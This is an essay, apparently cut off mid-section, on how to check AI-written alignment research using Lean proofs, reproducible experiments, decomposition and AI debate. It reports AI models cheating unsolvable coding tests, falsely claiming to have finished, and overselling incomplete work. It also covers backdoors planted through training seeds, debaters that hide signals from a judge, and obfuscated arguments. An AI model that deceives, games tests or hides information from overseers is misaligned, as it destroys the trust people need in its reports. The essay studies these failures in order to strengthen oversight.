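# Making alignment research easier to check: formal proofs, reproducible experiments, decomposition and cross-examination

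## What makes research hard to check, and four ways to make it easier

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable. Research on it includes training methods, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, tools for reading a model's internal computations, and mathematical theory about what a training scheme can guarantee. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI companies have begun handing it to AI systems and plan to hand over a growing share.

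Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described the company's version of the plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). People would build a "minimal viable product", an AI researcher just good enough to make alignment progress faster than they can, rather than try to solve alignment once and for all. They would spend their own time evaluating what it produced. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported that the company's Claude models were writing almost all of its research code.

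The plan depends on whether people can tell good output from bad, which current systems do not make easy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collects examples of convincing but false proofs, incomplete work that the system oversells, and plain cheating. On coding tasks that have no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. In most fields, later experiments eventually expose a wrong result, but an over-optimistic result in alignment can lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

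The volume of research can also make it hard to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) points out that human referees could not read that many in any reasonable time. Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version that a computer could check.

### The checking-producing gap

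The checking-producing gap is how much less work it takes to check a piece of research reliably than to produce it. An example with invented numbers shows how a technique can widen this gap. A researcher spends 100 hours finding and writing up a proof, and a referee needs 20 hours to check it line by line. The researcher then spends another 50 hours on formalization, which means rewriting the theorem and its proof in a language that a computer program can check. The program checks the proof, but a reader still needs 1 hour to make sure that the formal theorem matches what the researcher claims. Formalization has therefore raised production time from 100 hours to 150 and cut the time people spend checking from 20 hours to 1.

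With a single reader, formalization raises the total time from 120 hours to 151, because it adds more work for the producer than it saves the checker. It starts to save time overall with the third reader (153 hours in all, against 160 without formalization). If the producer is an AI system with plenty of time and the checker is one of a few people qualified to judge the work, formalization may be worthwhile even with one reader.

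The definition includes "reliably" because a quick check, such as a ten-minute skim of a proof, is of little use if it misses most errors.

### Is judging alignment work easier than doing it?

Leike's plan relies on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which he considers very general. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of puzzles has solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Similarly, spectators can tell who is winning a chess match even if they could not play at that level, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build.

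Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write but only 12 to review (four reviews of three hours each). Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they made the same decision on 77 per cent of them. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate. It is less impressive when compared with chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would still agree on 62.5 per cent of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, because both committees can make the same mistake. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

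He also argues that if judging alignment research were no easier than doing it, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve the problem again. That is true, and it shows how important the principle is, but it is more a reason to hope that the principle holds than evidence that it does.

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, takes the same side in stronger terms. He writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who in Christiano's account argues that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, though he appeals to practical experience and gives little argument.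 He also concedes to Yudkowsky that people usually settle technical disagreements by seeing what works, but will have to rely on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions in alignment.

The best argument for doubt is that research selected for approval may not be sound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in a thousand of the ten-page alignment proposals a reviewer would approve is sound. A system that searches for approval would not favor the sound proposals over the rest, and searching harder would not help. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that when a research system is trained on human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

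The count alone doesn't show that readers can't learn from AI authors, because it would apply equally to human authors, and readers do learn from them. But a human author usually wants to be right and can tell readers how the idea came about. Whether an AI author can do the same depends on the review. If the review is long and well-informed critics take part, sound work may become the easiest way to pass. Even then, a reviewer can confirm a flaw that somebody points out but has no comparable way to confirm that nothing is missing.

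Leike concedes part of this. An author who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will pass the code. He also thinks that when reviewers don't dare run a suspicious program before reading it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. His examples make a good case that judging takes little effort. They provide much less evidence on the doubters' question, which is how often the judgement is right when the author has optimised the work to get past the judge.

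### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

What makes research hard to check probably differs from task to task. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing code for an alignment experiment to a given specification, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as reading a transcript of a model at work and deciding whether it was trying to mislead the user, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

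Some fuzzy tasks cause little trouble. People can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed, because adding reviewers with the same bias would not help. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment, where researchers often study a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have some flaw. Researchers must then judge how much an experiment on it reveals about whether a different and more capable system is secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts can all feel sure of the answer and all be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905.

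Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy decisions. An AI system that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and which results to report.

Leike now describes automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, and reports that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of a year. He doubts that this blocks the plan. Several areas of alignment research have a score that researchers can try to improve. For example, to measure how well-behaved a model is, one AI system tries to lure it into misconduct and another grades the transcript. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. For results without a score, he suggests having models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication catches accidental errors, but an error of interpretation will recur each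 time. Two kinds of work are hardest to score: conceptual arguments that neither experiment nor proof can settle, and the overall judgement that a system is safe to deploy.

### Four techniques

Formal proof is the oldest and strictest of the four techniques. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, which are statements the system takes as true without proof. For example, a proof by induction that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n checks n = 0 and then shows that if the claim holds for n, it holds for n + 1. It holds for n + 1 because (n + 1)³ − (n + 1) equals (n³ − n) + 3n(n + 1), and since either n or n + 1 is even, 6 divides the added term. A person, an AI system or a search program can write such a proof. The proof assistant translates it into elementary steps, and its kernel, a small core program,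 checks each step against the rules and rejects the proof if one fails. Only the kernel needs to be trustworthy, because a mistake in whatever found the proof can make the check fail but cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

A reader still has to check a Lean proof for added axioms and for the word "sorry". Lean proofs normally rest on three standard axioms, but an author can add more, and anything can be proved from a false axiom. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes Lean carry on as if the proof were there. This is useful for unfinished work, but a reader who misses it may think an unproved theorem has been proved. Lean gives a warning when a proof contains "sorry", and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Eigner and colleagues count a Lean result as a proof only if it depends on no axioms beyond the three standard ones and the file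 contains no "sorry".

For experiments, the counterpart is a reproducible pipeline, with code, data and settings packaged so that someone else can rerun the experiment and get the reported result. Eigner and colleagues describe a strict version for statistics. An AI agent writes the analysis for two independent software environments and freezes all the code before running any of it, so that it cannot adjust a setting after seeing a result. Both environments use a digital fingerprint to confirm that they have the same data file. The agent then compares their outputs number by number, to within one part in a million for quantities that a formula gives directly. Eigner and colleagues have not evaluated the system, and they note that agreement shows the computation is right for those data and that plan, but not whether the plan itself was right.

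Decomposition splits a claim into subclaims that people can check separately and that together imply the whole. A safety argument might be split into a theorem, three experiments and a judgement that the experiments resemble real use. Different people can then check the parts that fit their expertise, though the last part still requires judgement. According to Bowkis and colleagues, decomposition helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the original claim. Nobody yet knows how far that holds for the hardest alignment questions.

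Cross-examination makes the author answer hostile questions. Its best-known form in AI safety is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, asks two strong AI systems a question. One argues for an answer and the other against it. The first gives its reasons, and the second attacks the one it considers weakest. To defend that reason, the first usually has to break it into smaller ones, and the second again chooses which to attack. This continues until they reach a point the judge can settle directly. The judge then names a winner, which receives the reward in training. The judge never has to follow the whole argument. If the answer is false, some step in its defence must be false too, and the hope is that an opponent as capable as the author will find that step and focus the debate on it.

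An author facing criticism can also switch between two meanings of a word, using "honest" to mean "says nothing false" in one answer and "hides nothing" in the next. To guard against this, the questioner can ask the same question of a separate copy of the author that doesn't know what criticism is coming. If the copies disagree, the judge can tell that the author switched meanings.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

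Eigner and colleagues model any check of research by a tool as having three parts: a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author says. The artefact is what someone runs or proves, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A good tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but no tool ensures that the artefact matches the claim. If a script leaves out half the data, for example, the verdict can be correct but apply to a different claim from the author's.

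They tried this on the sentence "The largest value of f(x) = x e^(−x) on [0, ∞) is 0.37." The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.36788, at x = 1. Their software identified two readings of the sentence and checked both. Lean proved the claim false if 0.37 is exact, and true if 0.37 is rounded, meaning the maximum is at least 0.365 and less than 0.375. Both proofs are correct, and only the sentence's author can say which reading was intended. Lean took 19 seconds in total to check both readings and the divisibility claim about n³ − n.

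Eigner and colleagues separate two standards for the step from claim to artefact. Statement fidelity means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the author's claim, with the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, including any numbers. Argument fidelity means that the formal proof also follows the author's written argument. Statement fidelity is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but an author who wants to know whether their own reasoning holds up needs both.

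A reader can translate the artefact literally back into a sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", and compare that sentence with the claim. An AI system can do the translating, though it may misread the artefact just as it misread the claim. Asking several AI systems gives less protection than it seems to, because systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with one another.

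## A theorem about AI debate, proved in Lean

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) of Google DeepMind proved a theorem about how little human judgement a debate needs, and checked their proof in Lean. They wanted to fix a weakness in the 2018 debate proposal. It assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed far more computation than any real system could do. In the new protocol, an honest debater needs only moderately more computation than solving the problem would take, and the amount of human judgement need not grow with the length of the computation.

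### The protocol

The two AI systems debate the result of a long computation, which can be any written plan that someone carries out step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some steps are mechanical, such as the statistics, while others need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. The mathematical model replaces human judgement with an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions.

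If raters always gave the same answer to the same question, the debate would be simple. One system, the proposer, writes out every step of the computation. The other, the challenger, names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the result is false, an honest challenger can find a wrong step by redoing the computation.

But raters disagree. If three quarters of them would call a study flawed, then neither "flawed" nor "not flawed" is a wrong step. The debaters therefore argue about probabilities. The protocol treats the computation as a string of bits (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each round adds one bit:

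1. The proposer states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. A separate copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either copy picks at random, the result is random too, and neither side can rig it.
3. The next bit is 1 if this number is no larger than the stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
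4. The challenger either lets the round stand or challenges the stated probability.

After a challenge, the judge asks the oracle that one question many times. The proposer wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the stated probability, and loses otherwise. If the challenger never objects, the proposer wins if the last bit is 1 and loses if it is 0.

Suppose a plan asks three questions and ends in 1 if at least two answers are yes. Raters would say yes to each question with probability 0.3, so the plan ends in 1 with probability 0.216. A dishonest proposer claims that it is at least two thirds. If the proposer states a probability of 0.9 for a yes to the first question, the challenger objects, the judge finds a figure near 0.3, and the proposer loses. If the proposer states 0.301 for every question, the lie is too small for the challenger to contest, but it raises the chance of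 a final 1 only to about 0.217.

### How small lies add up

Small lies can do more damage in other computations. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and holds only if every step does, and raters would accept each step with probability 0.998. They would accept all 1,000 with probability 0.135. A proposer that states 1 instead of 0.998 for each step makes acceptance certain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by limiting how sensitive the computation can be. A computation is K-Lipschitz if small changes in the oracle's probabilities change the probability of a final 1 by less than K times as much:

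|P(final bit is 1 with oracle O) − P(final bit is 1 with oracle O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

This must hold for the real oracle O, every alternative oracle O′ and every input. K is at most 3 in the three-question plan and at least 432 in the 1,000-step argument, because there a change of 0.002 per step moves the result by 0.865. The judge's tolerance after a challenge is 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up, so the judge checks more sensitive computations more strictly.

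### The theorem and its price

Two probabilities describe how well a debate protocol works. Completeness is the lowest probability that an honest proposer wins when its claim is true, whatever the challenger does. Soundness is the highest probability that a dishonest proposer wins when its claim is false and the challenger is honest. A good protocol makes the first high and the second low.

Theorem 6.2, the paper's main result, applies to any K-Lipschitz computation of T steps that ends in 1 with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no. For these computations, the protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates raises the honest side's chance of winning to about 98 per cent.

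If each question to the oracle has length l, then up to constant factors each debater does K²T log T work and the judge does K² + l log T. The judge asks the oracle roughly K² questions. That number doesn't depend on T, so for a fixed K, a plan with a billion steps needs no more human answers than one with a thousand.

The constant factors are large, however. With K = 1 and the constants in the paper, a challenge takes about 20 million answers (192 × 150² × ln 100). In the caffeine example, if the proposer states that 75% of raters would find a flaw, the actual share must be within about 0.17 percentage points of that. A judge who carried out the plan without debaters would need at most T answers, so a challenged debate saves human effort only on plans with more than about 20 million steps. A sharper proof could probably lower that figure.

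The dependence on K matters more. A challenge in the 1,000-step argument would take nearly 4 trillion answers, which is far more work than reading all 1,000 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Many arguments about AI safety do not meet that condition because they are long chains of reasoning in which every step matters.

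### What Lean checked

Irving announced the Lean proof in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), calling the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". Irving's main purpose was to learn Lean 4, the current version of the language. The result is still a useful test of statement fidelity, because the formal statement differs from the original theorem in several places.

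| | Paper | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Copies of the debaters pick them | An outside source supplies them |
| Challenger's decision | After seeing the new bit | Before seeing the new bit |
| Costs | Running time and oracle questions | Oracle questions only |
| Sensitivity limit K | Must hold for every input | Must hold for the input under debate |
| Numerical constants | As given above | Different |

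The paper mentions the change in random numbers and advises readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the Lean ones. The code's README, available on Lean's package index, Reservoir, as *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explains the differences in costs and in K and notes that the Lean version does not cover memory use. The weaker condition on K makes the theorem slightly stronger, because more computations satisfy that condition.

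The code that Irving posted changes when the challenger decides whether to object, and neither document lists this change. In the paper's protocol, a dishonest challenger can wait until it sees a bit it doesn't want and then object. This helps it little, because an honest proposer survives a challenge with probability above 49/50. The written proof covers this case, but the Lean proof is about a protocol in which it can't arise.

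A more serious difference between the paper and the Lean code concerns mechanical steps. Suppose a plan asks one question, to which 30 per cent of raters would say yes, and then copies the answer 10,000 times. By the paper's definition K is about 1, since copying doesn't depend on the raters. Whenever the proposer has to copy a 0, it can state a probability of 1/700 that the copy is a 1. That lie is small enough to fall within both the challenger's and the judge's tolerance. Over 10,000 copies a 1 will almost certainly appear, the later steps will copy it, and the proposer will win a debate that it should usually lose. The judge could prevent this by working out mechanical steps exactly, but the paper's protocol applies the same tolerance to them as to human judgements. The Lean code appears to treat every bit as an answer from the oracle. If so, K must also count copying errors, and it would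 no longer be small for this plan.

Lean cannot check which of these models the authors meant, so a reader has to compare them. The README describes seven files. One contains only details of the proof, which a reader can skip because Lean checks them. The others define probabilities, computations, the sensitivity limit and the protocol, and state the final theorems and the number of oracle questions. A reader has to understand those definitions and statements to know what was proved. Lean does not check comments, and one in the posted code gives a figure number that belongs to a different protocol in the paper.

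### From the theorem to safe AI systems

Most people care about the claim that debate would make real AI systems safer. Getting from the theorem to that claim requires several assumptions, and Lean checked none of them.

The proof treats human judgement as the standard of truth. If 90 per cent of raters would miss a subtle sign of deception in a transcript, an honest debater has to predict their mistake, and the protocol rewards it for doing so. The oracle can be random, which allows for disagreement between raters, but if raters share a bias, their biased answer counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions.

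They also assume that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately on any question, and concede that this may overestimate AI systems. The argument must also be one that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end, but an AI system might reach a correct conclusion through reasoning that no person could follow. A dishonest debater might also produce an obfuscated argument, which is a long, false argument whose error neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different protocol to address this problem.

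The theorem shows that honest strategies with good odds of winning exist, which is a reason to reward debaters for winning, but it does not show that training will find those strategies. The soundness guarantee also requires an honest challenger. Under the paper's plan, human raters answer the judge's questions during training, but nobody consults them once the system is in use. Users then trust the proposer's answer unless the challenger objects. If training has produced a challenger that misses errors or keeps quiet about them, the guarantee does not apply.

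### A hidden signal in an honest debate

Even if all those assumptions held, the theorem would cover only who wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what else a proposer could do with the same protocol while still winning. In its example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but the proposer also wants to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage, a question nobody asked the judge to settle.

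In their mathematical version, the proposer has one hidden bit. It works out each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the hidden bit is yes and subtracts Δ if it is no. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d) and the challenger is honest, the proposer's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the computation's true probability of ending in 1. But the shifts change how often each bit comes out as 1, so the transcript contains statistical information about the hidden bit. This information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript has revealed a substantial share of the hidden bit.

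With K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2400, and Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. A human judge would hardly notice such a signal, though a program that knew what to look for might. The result assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Holland and colleagues have not tested it on real AI systems. The result is better evidence of a gap in the guarantee than of a practical danger.

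The Lean theorem remains true, because it concerns only the probability that the judge accepts the claim. The protocol needs some tolerance, since even honest debaters estimate probabilities from samples, and the signal can fit within that tolerance. Lean could check a theorem about leaked information if someone wrote one, but it does not detect that one is missing.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger also object if the proposer's figures lean consistently in one direction over the last W rounds. Averaging over more rounds exposes smaller shifts, down to 1/(d√W), but the judge has to recheck every round in the window. Catching shifts of 1/(16d) requires W = 256. With K = 1, one such challenge would then take about 11 billion answers from raters, more than 500 times as many as an ordinary challenge.

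### Using Lean to list assumptions

A formal proof can also reveal which assumptions a familiar result needs. The AI company Axiom Math has formalized Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, a standard result in economics. The theorem concerns two people who start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either learns anything, and then receive different information. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

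To prove this, let C be the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves possible. Each person's private information divides C into parts. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability of rain is 0.6, it must be 0.6 in every part, so its average over C is also 0.6. If the second person's is 0.7, the average is 0.7. But both averages equal the prior probability of rain given C, which is the same for both people, so the averages cannot differ.

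This argument requires the two people to agree only on the probability of rain given C, which is less than a shared prior. A commenter in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* credited the Lean version with making this clear, after Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked on the theorem, asked what the formalization taught that experts didn't already know. Aaronson pointed out that experts had understood the need for a common prior for half a century. Philosophers had also listed assumptions that the usual statement omits, such as common knowledge that both people update their probabilities in the standard way.

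Press coverage overstated the result. Aumann's proof works, given his assumptions, but Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that nobody had proved the theorem before Axiom Math. The article, *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, first ran with "a broken proof" in its title instead of "an unproven proof". Scott Kominers, the Harvard economist who worked with the company, was more cautious, telling Lichtenberg that Aumann's proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized".

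Axiom Math's public code for the project, *Agree to Disagree*, includes both the output of the company's AI prover and a version that people cleaned up by hand. The code makes every assumption explicit, which helps a reader who doesn't know the field, even if specialists learn nothing new. But that reader can't learn from the code whether the assumptions hold for any real pair of people.

### The cost of missing libraries

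Formalizing a theorem takes much less work when someone has already defined the basic concepts. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains more than 210,000 theorems, but very little of the game theory that much alignment research uses. Irving had to define computations that consult an oracle before he could state the theorem about debate, which is a two-player game. He also wrote his own definition of probability, because Mathlib's version required extra proofs that sums converge. Readers have to check these definitions too, whereas many readers can rely on the same definitions in a shared library.

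Several groups are now building such libraries outside Mathlib. One on Reservoir covers repeated games and game trees, and has its own proof of Aumann's theorem. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for computational economics. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a smaller project on commitment in games, with automatic tests that show which axioms each of its 56 definitions and results depends on. Kominers and Axiom Math are planning a public library of economic theory called EconLib.

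Separate libraries can give different statements the same name. The Reservoir library lists two results under Aumann's theorem. One is the full theorem. The other concerns people who share both a prior and the same information, so their agreement follows almost immediately. A reader who sees only the name could mistake the easier result for the full theorem.

Old proofs also need maintenance, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. The debate proof depends on Mathlib 4.8.0, according to Reservoir's *debate* page. Axiom Math wrote its proof for Lean 4.28.0 and does not guarantee that it works with other versions. Anyone combining the two would probably have to update the debate proof first.

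## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof: when the formal and the written proof differ

If AI systems write much of alignment theory, they will probably also translate it into Lean, because few people have the skill and time to do so. OpenAI's recent work in mathematics is a large public test of this arrangement. In September 2026 the company announced that one of its systems had solved a famous open problem and that another of its models had translated the proof into Lean. Outsiders have since compared the written proof with the Lean version.

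### The announcement and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a solution in which a fluid starts at rest and its flow breaks down under a smooth outside force. The fluid forms a vortex that speeds up as it shrinks, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

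The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then translated the proof into Lean and checked it in 17 hours, which added only about a fifth to the time. OpenAI describes the model that found the proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so a weaker model could help check a stronger one's work when Lean checked every step.

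On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page written proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans". In October, Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reported that the Clay Institute had called the problem "apparently" solved and said that experts still needed to review the proof. None of these reports mentions an error or describes a finished review.

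Mathematicians also dispute whether OpenAI answered the right question. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The dispute is probably about the outside force. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two that allow such a force. A breakdown without an outside force would be a stronger result. Lean can't settle this, because a formal theorem can match the official wording exactly and still not answer what mathematicians most wanted to know.

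In October OpenAI released its large collection of AI-written manuscripts. Mediafax counts 722, in 372 families of related results, while Eigner and colleagues count 719. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, which may explain the difference. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

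OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results published in August, each with a Lean version. In October, fewer than half of the main results had one, and OpenAI warned that some of those without one might have problems. Mathematicians will have to check the results without Lean versions in other ways, for example by splitting a long proof into blocks.

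### How a wrong argument becomes a correct Lean proof

Statement fidelity concerns whether a Lean version proves the same thing as the written proof, and argument fidelity concerns whether it does so in the same way. Eigner and colleagues' full definition of statement fidelity covers the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there is". OpenAI proved that for every viscosity (a fluid's internal friction) there is a force that makes the fluid break down. A translator that swapped the two phrases would get the much stronger claim that one force works at every viscosity. An AI translator can also change how the statement is proved, and so lose argument fidelity, without anyone noticing.

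In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with school algebra. They took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it that factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a factor that is not negative for these values of x.

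When asked to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof, the model found the correct factorization and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would conclude that their own argument was right.

The usual method of automatic translation makes this outcome likely. The AI system drafts a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. The only test is whether the formal proof establishes the formal theorem. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the system has to find another argument. The system can also replace a correct argument. In another example, Bastounis and colleagues supplied a valid proof about symmetric matrices and got back a different valid proof.

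One of OpenAI's October manuscripts could contain an error of this kind even if it has a Lean version. A model that found a sign error while translating could correct it in the Lean code but not in the manuscript.

### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found similar changes in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. OpenAI needs a second function whose rate of change along a fixed slanted direction equals F, and a bound on how sharply this second function can vary. The paper's bound on the second function's first m derivatives uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses the first m + 5.

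The difference comes from the infinite series each version sums. A repeating function is a sum of waves, and the more derivatives it has, the faster its high-frequency waves shrink. If it has m + 4 derivatives, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives raises the exponent by m, and recovering the function from its rate of change raises it by one more, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms is finite because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent −4 instead of −3, so it needs one more derivative.

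The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more derivatives of F. This doesn't affect the main theorem, since a smooth function has derivatives of every order, and Lean verified the proof using the weaker bound. The paper's stronger bound also looks right, because it follows from the calculation above if an earlier estimate in the paper holds. But Lean hasn't checked the stronger bound, and a mathematician who believed that Lean had verified the whole paper might reuse it without realizing this.

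The other mismatch affects more of the argument. Later in the proof, to show that two solutions of the same problem must be identical, OpenAI bounds a term involving their difference in pressure. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The written proof cites a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by using an easier case and one more derivative. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare, so the Lean version gives little support to this step of the written proof.

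GPT-6 Astra, the model that produced the Lean version, could also help find these mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues asked it about each passage, and both times it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they told it where to look and what they suspected, which is much easier than searching 166 pages for an unknown problem. They also checked its answers by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

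They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Their findings therefore change little for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down.

The written argument matters more to people who want to build on the result. Suppose an AI system proves that a training method produces an honest model under five assumptions. A developer deciding whether to rely on the theorem can check the assumptions in the Lean statement, but a researcher who wants to drop one needs to know which steps of the proof depend on it. If the Lean proof takes a different route from the paper, the researcher may get the wrong answer from the paper and would have to study the Lean code instead, which can be a huge task. Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues.

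### What the undecidability result rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of automatic translation. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a given equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial for any number r, but it is meaningless if no such n exists.

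No such number exists for the equation x + y = n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean can nevertheless accept a translation of the textbook's claim. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers must always return a value, so it returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean then proves the identity. The proof is valid, but the translation has assigned a value to a number that does not exist.

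To avoid the mistake, a translator must know whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no computer program can work this out for every equation with nine or more unknowns besides n. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, could not do it. More complicated definitions make the task harder still, without limit. They conclude that no AI translator can always give an answer and always be faithful.

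That conclusion is about all possible inputs, and it doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular statement. The equation x + y = n, for example, takes one line to settle. Similarly, no program can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers often prove that a particular one does. The theorem also permits a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". A translator could also add "assuming that n exists" to the formal statement. That would not be strictly faithful, because the textbook didn't state the assumption, but a reader could see the problem.

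Eigner and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to keep a person involved in checking. It is a weak reason, because as far as anyone knows people can't solve these problems in general either. A better reason is that only the author knows which meaning was intended, as with the claim that a maximum "is 0.37". The Navier–Stokes mismatches arose because the translator was free to change the argument, not because of undecidability.

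Practical failures are more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check the translations for accuracy. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then read parts of the result. Meta had reported that it formalized 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any that were accurate. Brian Nugent read the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These comments cover a few books and do not give an error rate for the whole project, but they show that approval by Lean and by other AI systems can mean very little when the statements are wrong.

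### Auditing a translation

Translating the Lean code back into words can catch many errors, especially if the second translator doesn't know what the text ought to say. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation may be unfaithful too.

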